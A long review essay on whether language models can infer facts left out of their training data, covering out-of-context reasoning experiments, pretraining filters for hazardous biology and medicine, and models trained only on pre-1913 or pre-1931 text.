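Each equation describes a circle, and three circles normally fix the location, as they did for Paris in the travel guides. The researchers blurred the distances with a random error of up to 200 kilometres either way and then rounded them, which turns each circle into a wide band. But these errors largely cancel out over many distances. They have a standard deviation of about 120 kilometres, and there were 500 known cities for each hidden one. If those cities lay evenly in all directions, an ideal learner's error north to south, or east to west, would be about

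$$120 \times \sqrt{2/500} \approx 8 \text{ kilometres}.$$

The ten finetuned GPT-3.5 models were much less precise. Their predicted distances to new faraway cities were off by 283 kilometres on average. When asked which city a code name stood for, they named the right one 56% of the time. They might have scored well by answering "Paris" often, so the researchers also measured how often the models gave each answer when asked about a different code name. The models beat this baseline. They could also use what they had learned. Given five dishes, with the four wrong ones from neighbouring countries, they put an average probability of 57% on the right one.

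The 56% applies to famous cities, which Treutlein and colleagues chose after an earlier attempt went badly. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 named Istanbul, about 350 kilometres away, even when the training examples included distances to nearby Turkish cities. The documents contained more than enough evidence to tell the two apart, but it didn't overcome the model's strong tendency to name famous cities. This counts against the recovery position, because a fact removed from a corpus may also be one to which the model assigns a low probability.

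The researchers also put up to 200 of the training examples into the prompt of a GPT-3.5 model that they hadn't finetuned, and it did no better than the baseline at working out the cities. The finetuned models therefore probably worked them out during training, instead of recalling and combining examples when questioned.

### Coins, functions and parities

The second task involved four imaginary coins, two fair, one biased towards heads and one equally biased towards tails. Each document reported a single flip. For half the models, the biased coins in the training data landed on their favoured side 70% of the time, and for the other half 80%. Telling these two rates apart with 90% accuracy takes at least 122 flips. In 122 flips, a 70% coin lands on its favoured side about 85 times and an 80% coin about 98 times, both with a standard deviation of about 5, so the two distributions overlap only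 a little.

When asked to choose between 0.7 and 0.8, every model preferred 0.8, whichever coins it had trained on. But the preference was stronger in models that had trained on the 0.8 coins, and the researchers could use its strength to classify 22 of the 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models correctly. The models had therefore combined evidence from more than a hundred separate documents. However, someone who had only one of these models could not have told from its choice which coins it had trained on.

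In the functions task, GPT-3.5 was trained on inputs and outputs of 19 simple functions with random six-letter names. It could often write out a function's definition and work backwards from an output to an input. In a separate run with larger numbers, it even identified $x + 883$. But its success was erratic. It defined $x - 1$ correctly about 65% of the time but showed no sign of finding $x + 5$, often answering $x + 2$ or $x + 3$ instead. It was weak at combining two functions, although its training included combinations of other functions. It beat the baseline by 6% when applying one function to the output of another, and by 20% when adding or subtracting two outputs.

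A name such as "City 50337" helps a model link the documents that belong together. The mixture task provided no such name. Each document used one of two functions without naming it, and the model afterwards had to identify the two functions from five possibilities. A random pair would be right one time in ten. GPT-3.5 beat its baseline but did poorly.

For the parity task, the researchers gave each of eight variables the value 0 or 1. Each document said whether the sum of four to six of them was odd or even. Most of these sums reveal nothing about any one variable, just as the letter saying that the minister and the general were in the same city didn't reveal which city. After 32,000 examples, GPT-3.5 gave the correct values an average probability of 80%, versus 50% for guessing. Two sizes of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, also beat their baselines, but with twelve times as many examples.

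GPT-4 outperformed GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the researchers gave to both models; they left out the functions task because of its cost. On three of the four, GPT-4 was no better at the training task itself, so its advantage there came from using the hidden information better. This suggests that larger models are better at out-of-context inference, although OpenAI may have built or finetuned the two models differently.

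Treutlein and colleagues cautioned that scores varied a lot between runs and depended on how questions were worded. They had also written the documents for the experiment, whereas most of a real corpus is irrelevant to any one hidden fact. They thought the variety of a real corpus might help, however. They also thought the models of the time were unlikely to make such inferences in settings that matter for safety, where the reasoning would have to be much more complex.

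### Hidden labels and hidden facts

Before finetuning, GPT-3.5 had already been trained on text about Paris, its food and its distance from other cities. The researchers also stated at the start of every finetuning example and every question that a company had given ID codes to real cities. The finetuning data hid only the fact that "City 50337" was another name for Paris, whereas a curator wants to remove the underlying knowledge.

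The inequality $Nd > K$ from the dam example shows how much easier this is. Picking one of a thousand well-known cities takes about 10 bits. A learner that doesn't know where the city is needs about 7.5 bits for each distance, since there are about 180 rounded values between 2,000 and 20,000 kilometres. A learner that knows the location needs only about 2 bits, for the random error. Knowing the location therefore saves about 5 bits per distance, or 2,500 bits over 500 distances, which is 250 times what the label takes to store. The dam took 200 bits to describe and saved half a bit per document. Each hidden city also accounted for a fifth of the training examples, while the dam might affect one document in a million.

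The compression argument seems to describe what happens here. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, suggests that some of the reasoning happens during training, as the model "learns a way to compress the data". But the compression was easy because the model could reuse what it knew about Paris.

Work on the mechanism supports this reading. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) repeated the city and function tasks with Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. They left the network unchanged and trained only one fixed list of numbers, which they added to the activations at a single layer wherever the code name appeared. The model then answered questions about the hidden city or function at least as well as it did after the ordinary finetuning they tried. They conjecture that the model already represents the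 hidden concept and that training steers the model towards it.

The researchers call this hypothesis "fuzzy", and some details are puzzling. Repeating the training produced quite different lists of numbers, which were not much like the result of subtracting the model's activations for the code name from those for the real name. Success also depended on the training method. When the researchers adjusted every layer of the network, it showed almost no ability to answer questions about the hidden cities and functions, so a model can learn to predict the hints without gaining usable knowledge of what they point to.

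In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues similarly limited what a model could learn. They trained only the representations of invented words, using statements such as $a < b$ and $b < c$, then tested the model on conclusions such as $a < c$. Everything the model knew about ordering had to come from its earlier training.

Not every task in *Connecting the Dots* was about a label, however. The coins didn't exist before the experiment, so their biases were new facts, although of a familiar kind. The tasks can be arranged by how much a model had to add to what it knew:

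| Hidden thing | What the model already had | What it had to add |
|---|---|---|
| City 50337 | Paris and everything about it | A link to Paris |
| The function $x + 883$ | Addition | The number 883 |
| A coin's bias | The idea of a biased coin | The bias |
| The burst dam | Dams, floods and burial registers | The event, its place and its date |

The coin example is the most similar of these to the dam, and models gave their least useful direct answers on it. New facts with only two possible values can be easier to infer. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) finetuned Gemma 2 9B on 500 replies that suited a user of one gender. The model then chose answers that suited that gender, although no training text stated what it was.

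The inference would be harder than in the dam case if the curators had also removed the facts it draws on. Suppose they had deleted all mention of Paris before the original training. A learner could still use the distances to find a point in northern France, and could infer a large city there if other text implied one, but it couldn't learn about the Louvre from the distances.

### Two facts in separate documents

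The coin flips and distances were many hints of one kind, which a learner can add up. Other omitted facts follow from two different statements in different places. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested whether models combine such statements. They invented 693 pairs of facts, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city named Showing. They finetuned four models on these pairs, putting the two facts in separate documents and wording each fact 30 different ways. For 450 pairs, the training data also included a question that required both facts, to show the models what to do. They then asked the models such questions about the other 243 pairs, for instance where Russ's spouse was born.

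The models could recall each fact on its own, and they could usually combine the two if they wrote out the intermediate step. But when they had to answer immediately, all four did no better than chance. Two attempts to help Llama 3 8B failed. In one, the researchers made it store the first fact in earlier layers than the second, so that the network could look them up in order. In the other, they rewarded activations that represented Hay partway through the question.

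Llama 3 did better than chance if both facts had appeared in the same training document. It also succeeded sometimes when one of the facts was real. In those tests, the researchers trained it only on the invented fact, such as a made-up person's favourite programming language, and then asked who created that language. It gave the first fact correctly more than 99% of the time and the second about 65% of the time, but it answered the combined question correctly only about 20% of the time. Balesni and colleagues suspect that the network stores the answer to one question in a form that it can't use as the starting point for another, though this doesn't explain why one real fact makes a difference.

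These results suggest that curators have some protection against a model that answers immediately, but little against one that reasons in writing. Such a model can combine two harmless statements if it recalls both. The question about Russ's spouse includes both steps, but a question about why 300 people died one spring doesn't mention bridge contracts or the building code, so the model would have to recall them on its own.

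Newer models are better at combining facts without writing out intermediate steps. Evans recommends several 2025 blog posts by Ryan Greenblatt as "a notable update on past work". According to the title of one post, recent models can combine two or even three facts this way. Evans gives the example of asking who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. The answer is Camilo José Cela, and few documents are likely to mention both him and Swift.

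With real facts, it is hard to be sure that a model has joined separate hints. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, point out that a model may correctly name the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born just because it saw her name near "United States" in training. They therefore exclude questions in which the first name and the answer might have appeared together in training. Anyone testing a curated corpus needs the same precaution, because a passage that contains both names may be residual text.

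### Knowledge from pretraining that a model can't use

Most of the experiments so far placed their hints in finetuning data. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from its main corpus, has its own problems. In *Physics of Language Models* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, then finetuned them to answer questions about half of those people. The models had memorised the biographies almost perfectly but could answer almost no questions about the other half, even after seeing each person's biography 1,350 times. Adding varied versions of the biographies to the pretraining data helped a lot. Ordinary corpora describe well-known events in many ways, so this limit probably matters most for obscure events.

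Training for longer can help a model combine facts, at least on artificial data. Evans summarises an experiment in which Ye and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on symbolic facts. The networks first memorised the facts, then learned to combine them in ways like those they had seen, and only later in new ways. Balesni and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a small network took 50 passes over its data to learn to combine facts, and still failed on unfamiliar kinds of examples. A censored event may appear in far too few documents for longer training to have a similar effect.

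*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes active facts, which help a model infer something new, from inert ones, which it can only recall. One of its tests teaches a model to answer "crab" for Paris and then checks whether it also answers "crab" for Munich. A linear probe's ability to read the relevant facts from the model's activations before finetuning predicted this kind of inference better than the model's ability to recall them. So a model may recite all the surviving facts about the valley without drawing any conclusion from them.

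A model that does draw conclusions may draw false ones. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested five language models and argue that the same mechanism produces both correct inferences and invented facts. The models associate concepts that occur together, whether or not one causes the other. If a mine happened to close in the same spring as the dam burst, a model might connect the 300 burials with the mine. A confident answer about an omitted event is therefore weak evidence that the corpus implied it.

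Models can also pick up hints about which sources are reliable. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites findings that models absorb more from a source that other training text agrees with than from one it contradicts. This could help a model discount an unreliable contributor, but only if the curators have left in text that contradicts him.

### Testing a fact that is absent from pretraining

A direct test of whether models recover omitted facts would have to control the pretraining text, because a model has already learned about the world by the time it is finetuned. Researchers could delete statements of a real fact and leave its natural traces, but they could never be certain that they had deleted every statement. They could instead invent a fact and write its traces themselves. They would then know exactly what the corpus contained, but they might make the traces stronger than real ones.

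Suppose researchers invent 200 towns, each of which lost 300 people one spring, and toss a coin for each town to decide whether a burst dam or an epidemic killed them. For each town, they write documents that the cause would affect, such as bridge contracts, hospital accounts and letters, without stating the cause. They scatter these documents through a large corpus, pretrain a model on it, and ask the model how the people in each town died. Because a coin decided each cause, general knowledge about towns wouldn't help. Guessing would be right about half the time, with a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points, so a score above 60% would be unlikely to be luck.

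The researchers would need some comparisons to interpret a low score. A second model, pretrained without the 200 towns' documents, would show whether the names or the questions hinted at the answers. Another group of towns, for which the corpus stated the cause outright, would show whether the model could learn facts of this kind. The model that Sindlinger and colleagues trained would probably have failed that check. The researchers would also need an estimate of how well an ideal learner could do, like the figure of 122 coin flips. If the documents couldn't support a better score, the researchers could conclude nothing from the low score about the model's ability to infer.

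The number of documents per town should vary from a handful to several thousand, to show whether recovery begins near the point where knowing the fact saves more bits in predicting the traces than the fact takes to store. Some questions should ask for the cause directly, and others should require the model to use it, such as by asking which town most needed engineers that summer. Asking each question with and without written reasoning would also be useful, because Balesni and colleagues found a large difference between the two.

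Such a test would require pretraining at least two models large enough to learn rare facts, which is expensive. Researchers who filter a dangerous topic out of pretraining data already do similar training runs, but they don't know exactly which traces of the topic remain in the data.

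## Whether filtering a topic out leaves a model ignorant of it

Developers' attempts to filter dangerous topics out of pretraining data come closest to directly testing the effect of omitting a topic. If a trained model could reconstruct a topic from traces alone, these models should know much more about the filtered topics than their developers wanted.

### A model trained without hazardous biology

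The most detailed of these tests is *Deep Ignorance*, which Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues published at ICLR in 2026. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on about 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on the whole corpus and the others on versions without the documents that seemed relevant to biological weapons. They then tested all the models on the biology questions from WMDP, which cover harmless knowledge that tends to accompany dangerous knowledge.

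The researchers asked the questions in two ways. In the multiple-choice version, they showed the model four options together and it picked one. In the other version, they calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer on its own, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable answer as its choice.

| Training text | Multiple choice | Answers scored separately |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% |
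| Every flagged document deleted | 35.4% | 24.4% |
| Flagged documents deleted unless a classifier judged them harmless | 35.3% | 25.7% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% |

When the researchers scored each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than guessing. On multiple choice, they still scored about 10 points above chance, a gap too large to be luck over 868 questions. Either some knowledge got through the filter or the models could work out the answers from the options.

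There is good evidence that the answer options can give clues to the correct answer. Always picking the longest option would score 46% on the original test. Three other models all correctly answered 405 of the 1,273 questions without seeing the questions, and O'Brien and colleagues excluded those 405. But they kept a question if even one of the three models got it wrong, so weaker clues probably remain. The advantage also disappeared when the model couldn't compare options, as expected if it came from clues. But scoring answers separately is also the harder test, so it might miss a small amount of real knowledge.

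A failed experiment in the same paper gives another reason to distrust small differences in these scores. The researchers had a language model rewrite biology papers to be wrong and added them to the filtered training text, hoping to make the models even more ignorant. Further training on these papers often raised the filtered models' scores instead. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology writing helped the models exploit clues in the questions. A higher score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model has learned or inferred anything true about the topic.

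They also tested whether the filter had merely left the models unfamiliar with exam questions. They trained an unfiltered and a filtered model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice questions from other subjects, after removing those that mentioned suspect terms. Both scores rose by about 2 points, so the gap stayed the same.

### Whether the knowledge was absent or only hidden

A model might work out a topic from traces and still be unable to answer questions about it, as when a model memorises biographies but can't use them. If so, a little further training should bring the knowledge out, as it usually does when a model has learned a topic and then had it suppressed.

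By contrast, further training on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't change the filtered models' scores. Further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific papers raised them, but not to the level of the model trained on the whole corpus. If the filtered models had already inferred most of the topic, they should have caught up with much less training.

In the University of Oxford's announcement of the work, Casper said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". This overstates the results, because further training did improve the scores. In its summary of *Deep Ignorance*, the team more carefully describes the models as resistant to further training and says it doesn't expect filtering to withstand an unlimited amount of good data.

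The filtered models could also use the missing knowledge when it was given to them in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when given the relevant one. They had evidently learned enough general biology and English to follow the abstracts, so a lack of background or reading ability can't fully explain why they failed to work out the facts themselves.

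But the filter may also have removed many of the traces. In the researchers' checks, the list of suspect terms caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44 to 58% of the documents it flagged were relevant. The rest were related text from which a model might have inferred something, so the strict filter is a poor test of what happens when curators delete only direct statements. The version with a classifier is a better test because it kept flagged documents that looked harmless. The models it produced were almost as ignorant.

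### Removing medicine word by word

Neil Rathi and Alec Radford came closer to deleting only statements. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, they used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. One kind of filter deleted whole documents about medicine. The other removed only individual medical words and phrases, so in an article about growing lettuce without soil, it might hide a mention of salmonella and keep everything else.

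The word-by-word filter, known as token filtering, was much stronger than document filtering. On the recovery position, one might expect it to be weaker, because it keeps the sentences around the missing words in the corpus and so should leave more traces. Rathi and Radford measured the effect by how much compute (the total amount of calculation in training) an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. For their largest model, the unfiltered version would need about one seven-thousandth as much compute as the token-filtered version, and about one thirtieth as much as the document-filtered version.

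These ratios are easier to picture as model sizes. When developers increase parameters and training text in proportion, as Rathi and Radford did, compute grows with the square of the parameter count. A 1.8-billion-parameter model trained without medical documents was therefore about as good at medical prediction as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters, and one trained with token filtering was about as good as an unfiltered model with 20 million. The smallest model in their series had 61 million, so the figure of 7,000 seems to depend on extending their trend below the models they trained, although the large difference between the two filters does not.

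Part of the effect on prediction is automatic. A model that never has to produce medical words in training will give them low probabilities, even if it has inferred some medicine, much like the ideal predictor in the Warsaw example. Rathi and Radford recognised this problem and also gave their largest models medical exams. All the filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical entrance and licensing questions. On open questions from the public, another language model judged answers from models trained with token filtering correct at most a tenth as often as answers from the unfiltered model. One filtered model wrote that bone cysts are a type of bacteria.

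A linear probe on the filtered models' activations could tell medical words from other words almost as well as one on an unfiltered model's, but it was much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford think the models were separating words they had trained on from words they hadn't. This is a weak form of detecting a gap in the archive, since the models had learned where the missing subject began but little about what it contained.

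### Why the gap grows with scale

If better predictors recover more of what curators delete, then larger models should suffer less from filtering. Rathi and Radford found the opposite across their range, for both kinds of filter. A short calculation shows what that means. Suppose loss on medical text falls with compute $C$ as $aC^{-\alpha}$ for unfiltered models and as $bC^{-\beta}$ for filtered ones. Setting the two losses equal gives

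$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{\text{compute of the filtered model}}{\text{compute of an equally good unfiltered model}} = \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/\alpha} C^{\,1-\beta/\alpha}.$$

The slowdown stays constant if both kinds of model improve at the same rate ($\beta = \alpha$), shrinks if the filtered models improve faster ($\beta > \alpha$), and grows if they improve more slowly ($\beta < \alpha$). If $\beta$ were half of $\alpha$, for instance, a hundred times more compute would make the slowdown ten times larger.

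The larger models in this experiment had two advantages in recovering medical knowledge. They had more room to store what they inferred, and they saw more traces because they trained on about thirty times as much text as the smallest models. In the dam example's terms, $N$ grew with the model. They still fell further behind the unfiltered models, because any gain from additional traces was smaller than what the unfiltered models gained from additional medical text.

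Anthropic found a similar pattern with GRAM, a method that keeps knowledge with both harmless and dangerous uses in a module that the developer can switch off. It tested seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. At every size, switching the module off worked as well as filtering the data, and the difference between having the module on and off was greater in larger models.

This evidence counts against the recovery position only within the range tested. The filtered models' medical predictions still improved with scale, so the widening gap doesn't show that they learned nothing from traces. There could also be a threshold, like the one for the dam, at which filtered models begin to catch up after falling behind for a long time. Rathi and Radford warn of "U-shaped" scaling, in which a sufficiently capable model learns the subject from a few examples that slip through the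 filter. Filtering would then have failed, but the model would be learning medicine from those examples rather than inferring it from everything else.

### French in English pages

A model can learn a surprising amount from the text that a filter misses. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model that Radford helped build, picked up some basic French even though its developers trained it on English documents. It could do so because English writers sometimes quote French. On one page in the corpus, for example, someone said in English that he wasn't the cleverest man in the world, then added a sentence in French.

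GPT-2 learned its French from a very small amount of French text rather than recovering the language from English. That French was scattered through English pages, where a filter for whole documents would leave it. English text contains many traces of France, including borrowed words, menus and accounts of holidays, but these don't determine how French forms its past tense. Even Sutskever's argument about learning to translate without a dictionary requires a body of text in each language.

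Medical words are scattered in the same way, which probably explains why the token filter was so much stronger than the document filter. The token filter left more surrounding text but fewer medical snippets. If the models had relied mainly on the surrounding text, they should have learned more medicine after token filtering, but they learned less.

A second experiment supports this explanation. Rathi and Radford simulated worse filters by reversing some labels at random, so that the filter kept some medical words and removed some harmless ones. When the filter was already fairly accurate, even a small increase in errors made it much less effective. The random errors added medical text and removed a little of everything else, so the model's additional knowledge must have come from the medical text.

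A model with broad knowledge also needs less text about a missing subject to learn it. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) reports that filtering out a domain delays a model's learning of it, and that a few per cent of the domain's tokens are enough for the model to recover it. The experiments included astronomy, in 300-million-parameter models, and the programming language Rust, in a 7-billion-parameter model. For Rust, the researchers kept 3% of the relevant text during the first part of training and then restored the rest.

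This fits the calculation about the dam. Someone who knows several programming languages can describe Rust briefly by saying how it differs from them, so general knowledge lowers $K$, the number of bits needed to store the new subject. General knowledge doesn't supply those differences, which still have to come from another source.

The quick return also seems to conflict with *Deep Ignorance*, where 300 million relevant tokens didn't restore the missing biology. The amount of text may explain the difference. If the documents that the strict filter deleted from the main training set were of average length, they totaled about 42 billion tokens, and 300 million is less than 1% of that. But much of the deleted text was harmless, so 300 million tokens would be a larger share of the relevant text that was deleted, and the two results are hard to compare exactly.

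### A smaller effect at Anthropic

Filtering has also had much weaker effects. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that targeted information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A classifier scored every document in the pretraining corpus for harmfulness, and the researchers removed those above a threshold. They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one with the filter and one without, on the same number of documents.

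The filter lowered the score on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would give 25%. The researchers describe this as a 33% reduction, because the model lost a third of its advantage over guessing:

$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{2.9}{8.7} \approx 33\%.$$

By the same measure, the strict filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 42% of the advantage on multiple choice and all of it when the researchers scored answers separately. The two studies' multiple-choice results are closer than they appear in the summaries. If Chen and colleagues used questions with clues in the options, as seems likely, their filter may also have removed more knowledge than the drop in score indicates. For example, if such clues were worth 4 points to both models, the part of the advantage that came from knowledge would have fallen from 4.7 points to 1.8, or by about 60%.

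The experiment also shows how hard it is to know what a filter has missed. Of the six classifiers, a large language model with written instructions was the best at sorting artificial documents into harmful and harmless. But when the researchers combined it with the smaller classifier they eventually chose, the filter slightly increased the trained model's score on the dangerous questions. They suspect real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents. A developer who checked only the artificial documents would have picked the wrong filter and might have attributed the model's remaining knowledge to traces.

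Chen and colleagues found no significant loss on their tests of harmless abilities at the filtering threshold they chose. But they found that with a more aggressive filter, the model would lose mostly ordinary chemistry and biology.

### Wei's objection and a reply

Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, was later more pessimistic. He wrote on X that Anthropic had considered filtering for chemical and biological weapons and decided against it. Removing only very specific information had "relatively small effects" on what models could do in these fields, and broader filtering had mixed results. He thought more research might have helped, but success would probably have required removing a very broad range of biology and chemistry, which would make the models much less useful to scientists. He also expected filtering to matter less as models do their own research with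 tools. Anthropic instead relies on classifiers that monitor what users ask and what models answer.

Wei's account is the best practical support for the idea that curators can't remove one topic cleanly. If dangerous knowledge is entangled with ordinary science, curators must either leave in what is needed to reconstruct it or delete the science too.

A *Deep Ignorance* researcher replied in an online discussion that people should want more evidence before changing their minds about filtering in either direction. He asked whether Anthropic had run these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones, how careful the filter was, and whether the tests resembled textbook questions or practical work. He also asked how much related knowledge the models had lost, and whether Anthropic had replaced the deleted documents. In his own project, replacing them with extra general biology had prevented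 most of the loss of related knowledge. He agreed that simple filters would struggle to remove a topic precisely, but thought too little is publicly known about filtering to say yet how precise it could be.

Wei's post gives no scores, model sizes or descriptions of the filters, so outsiders can't answer these questions. His report is still some evidence, because Anthropic had a strong reason to want a cheap safeguard that worked.

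### What could explain the disagreement

Wei was writing about what a model can do, while *Deep Ignorance* mostly tested its factual knowledge. A narrow filter could affect these two things very differently. Suppose curators delete every soufflé recipe from a corpus but keep the rest of the cookery and food science. A model trained on the remaining text would be unable to name the person who published the first soufflé recipe. It might still give useful advice on making a soufflé, because the remaining text covers beating egg whites, folding a batter and controlling an oven. Similarly, a narrow filter could remove specialised facts from a model without affecting most of the skills that Anthropic was worried about.

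This is a case of recovery if the model infers an omitted fact from the remaining text, such as that trapped air will make the dish rise. If it only gives competent advice on eggs and ovens, it is repeating text that the curators kept. Both would make filtering look ineffective, and Wei's report doesn't distinguish between them.

*Deep Ignorance* makes a related distinction between knowledge and tendencies. Two other groups had filtered toxic or harmful text from their training data, and sometimes found that the resulting models were easier to provoke into bad behaviour after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that being abusive doesn't require precise information, whereas knowing a scientific fact does, and that this information appears in only a small part of the corpus. A model can learn to insult people from novels, arguments and football reports, but it is unlikely to learn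 a particular laboratory result from them.

The breadth of a filter affects how much it harms the model's other abilities, as well as how well it removes the topic. The strict filter in *Deep Ignorance* reduced the score on MMLU, the broad academic exam, from 44.9% to 43.2%, a small drop given that it deleted a twelfth of the documents. The researchers were surprised by how little harm it did. But MMLU mostly tests what a student learns from textbooks, and a working biologist might notice losses that it doesn't measure. Rathi and Radford's token filter slightly lowered scores in biology, the subject closest to medicine, and had no noticeable effect on other sciences. When they made the filter more aggressive, the models got worse at everything.

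A developer could limit this drawback by making two models from one filtered base. The *Deep Ignorance* researcher who replied to Wei suggested giving the public a model without the dangerous material and training a second model on that material for registered scientists. The second model would need the deleted text, which is another sign that he doesn't expect a model to work it out from the rest.

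Tools could also explain part of the disagreement. A model that can search the web may find on its own the kind of abstract that someone had to give the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*. This is a serious weakness of filtering for a company that sells such models, but it isn't evidence about whether traces of the topic remain in the corpus.

The remaining difference is size. The public experiments used models with at most about 7 billion parameters, and O'Brien and colleagues stopped training theirs once the unfiltered model got about half the WMDP questions right. Anthropic's commercial models are much more capable. In the discussion of Wei's post, one participant suggested that as models get better at generalising, they can infer the missing parts from what they know. Another objected that there was seemingly no evidence for this. That objection is fair for filtering experiments, where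 the published trends point in the opposite direction. GPT-4's better results in *Connecting the Dots* are some indirect evidence for the suggestion, but the hidden facts there left far denser hints than a deleted topic usually would.

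## What readers and models recover from text limited by date or by censorship

Some corpora lack a topic even though nobody filtered it out. A library that stopped buying books in 1913 has no direct account of the First World War, and researchers have begun to train models on collections like this. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe training a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose that date because American copyright on those works has expired. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe training TypewriterLM, a model about half that size, on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913. Almost 98% of that text came from books in Harvard's library.

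A cutoff date removes more traces of an event than most censors would. In the dam example, the burial register, the bridge contracts and the memoirs all date from after the dam burst, so a corpus that ended the day before would contain only traces of the causes, such as an engineer's letter about a crack. A date-limited model's failure to predict later events is therefore weak evidence about what it could recover from a censored archive.

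Scientific discoveries make a fairer test, because the laws of nature affected what people observed and wrote long before anyone worked them out. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly faster than Newton's law predicts, so a corpus that ends in 1911 contains evidence of the discrepancy, even though Einstein didn't explain it with general relativity until 1915.

### How later facts got into earlier books

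Any test of this kind depends on the cutoff having worked, and it often hasn't. Luo and colleagues looked for the sources of three facts that versions of TypewriterLM shouldn't have known:

| What the model knew | Probable source |
|---|---|
| Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918 | *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882 |
| The Civil Rights Act dates from 1964 | *Journal of the House of Representatives*, a series that began in 1789 |
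| The International Labour Organization dates from 1919 | Not found |

The first two errors have the same cause. The Harvard data may date a series by the year it began, so a filter that uses this date keeps every later volume. Levine and colleagues had similar trouble with misdated documents and with old books containing introductions and footnotes by later editors. When asked who was president in 1936, talkie named Franklin Roosevelt and listed laws from his New Deal. It also had information about the United Nations and the division of Germany.

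A model could conceivably have inferred some of this. Roosevelt was governor of New York in 1930, and a shrewd reader of that year's newspapers might have guessed that he would be president by 1936. But nobody could have worked out the name "Agricultural Adjustment Act". Such names and dates are too arbitrary to infer, so a model that gives several correctly has almost certainly read them in residual text.

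An even clearer case comes from *Lüshi-1840*, in which Liu (2026) wanted to train a model only on classical Chinese text written before 1840. The available collections don't give publication dates, so Liu initially dated many of the books by the first dynasty name in their opening lines. This method assigned the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the sixth-century Liang dynasty. When Liu gave the resulting model a list of reign names ending with that of the emperor who ruled in 1840, it continued with the next one. The court chose a reign name only when a new emperor took the throne, so the model could not have inferred this one from text written before 1840.

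Liu dated the books again with the help of a modern language model and trained a second model on 12,262 of them. Both models completed a sentence about the "fire-wheel carriage", a mid-nineteenth-century term for a train. The first wrote that it was "what is now called a train", which it must have learned from a later text. The second wrote that the carriage got its name from "the force of fire". This is a sensible inference from the parts of the word, but it doesn't mention rails, steam or passengers.

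The second corpus wasn't clean either. Liu searched it for signs of later writing that the cleaning rules hadn't checked for, and found at least four books that seemed to date from after 1840. One medical classic still contained 2,741 editor's notes from 1924. None of Liu's tests on the model had revealed this material. Anyone who claims that a date-limited model made a discovery therefore has to search the corpus as well as test the model.

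Modern tools can also introduce later knowledge. Levine and colleagues found that the most accurate software for transcribing scanned pages tends to insert invented modern facts into the text. They also used Claude models to teach talkie to hold a conversation, which they acknowledge influenced its behaviour. *SciTBERT* (2026) points out that software for cutting text into tokens, if built from recent text, may treat a term that became common only later as a single unit. The model's vocabulary then already reflects which terms would matter. Luo and colleagues avoided this by building their own software from the historical corpus.

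### Whether the models anticipated later events

Luo and colleagues asked several date-limited models about 1,744 events between 1700 and 2025. Each question described an event and asked what it was and when it happened. Under the strict standard, a model had to give the right year and a correct detail that wasn't in the question. The version of talkie trained for conversation met this standard for 34.5% of the events before its cutoff and for none of the 1,025 events after it. The best version of TypewriterLM met it for 6.2% of the events before its cutoff and for one of the 1,168 events after it.

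Under a looser standard that ignored the year, talkie scored 53.3% on events before its cutoff and 0.9% on events after it, or nine events. These nine answers could be leaks, lucky guesses or real inferences, and the scores don't show which. The questions also gave the models a lot of help. For example, a question about the start of the New Deal in America reveals that the New Deal happened.

Code length gives a more sensitive measure, because a model can predict a passage slightly better without being able to answer a question about it. Liu used court annals that historians compiled between 1914 and 1927, which cover the years from 1645 to 1911. Some passages are harder than others for every model, so Liu divided the date-limited model's code length by that of a modern model:

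$$\text{relative code length} = \frac{\text{bits per character under the date-limited model}}{\text{bits per character under a modern model}}$$

This ratio was 0.96 for events up to 1820 and 1.33 for events after 1840, a rise of 38%. When Liu compared other modern models with one another in the same way, the ratio hardly changed between the two periods.

The rise began before 1840. The court chronicles that made up most of the corpus for this dynasty end in 1820, and the model's predictions became worse after that. To check this explanation, Liu trained smaller models on different selections of text. Adding later court records reduced the rise from 33% to 16%, and the models with and without those records began to differ in the 1820s, when the records start.

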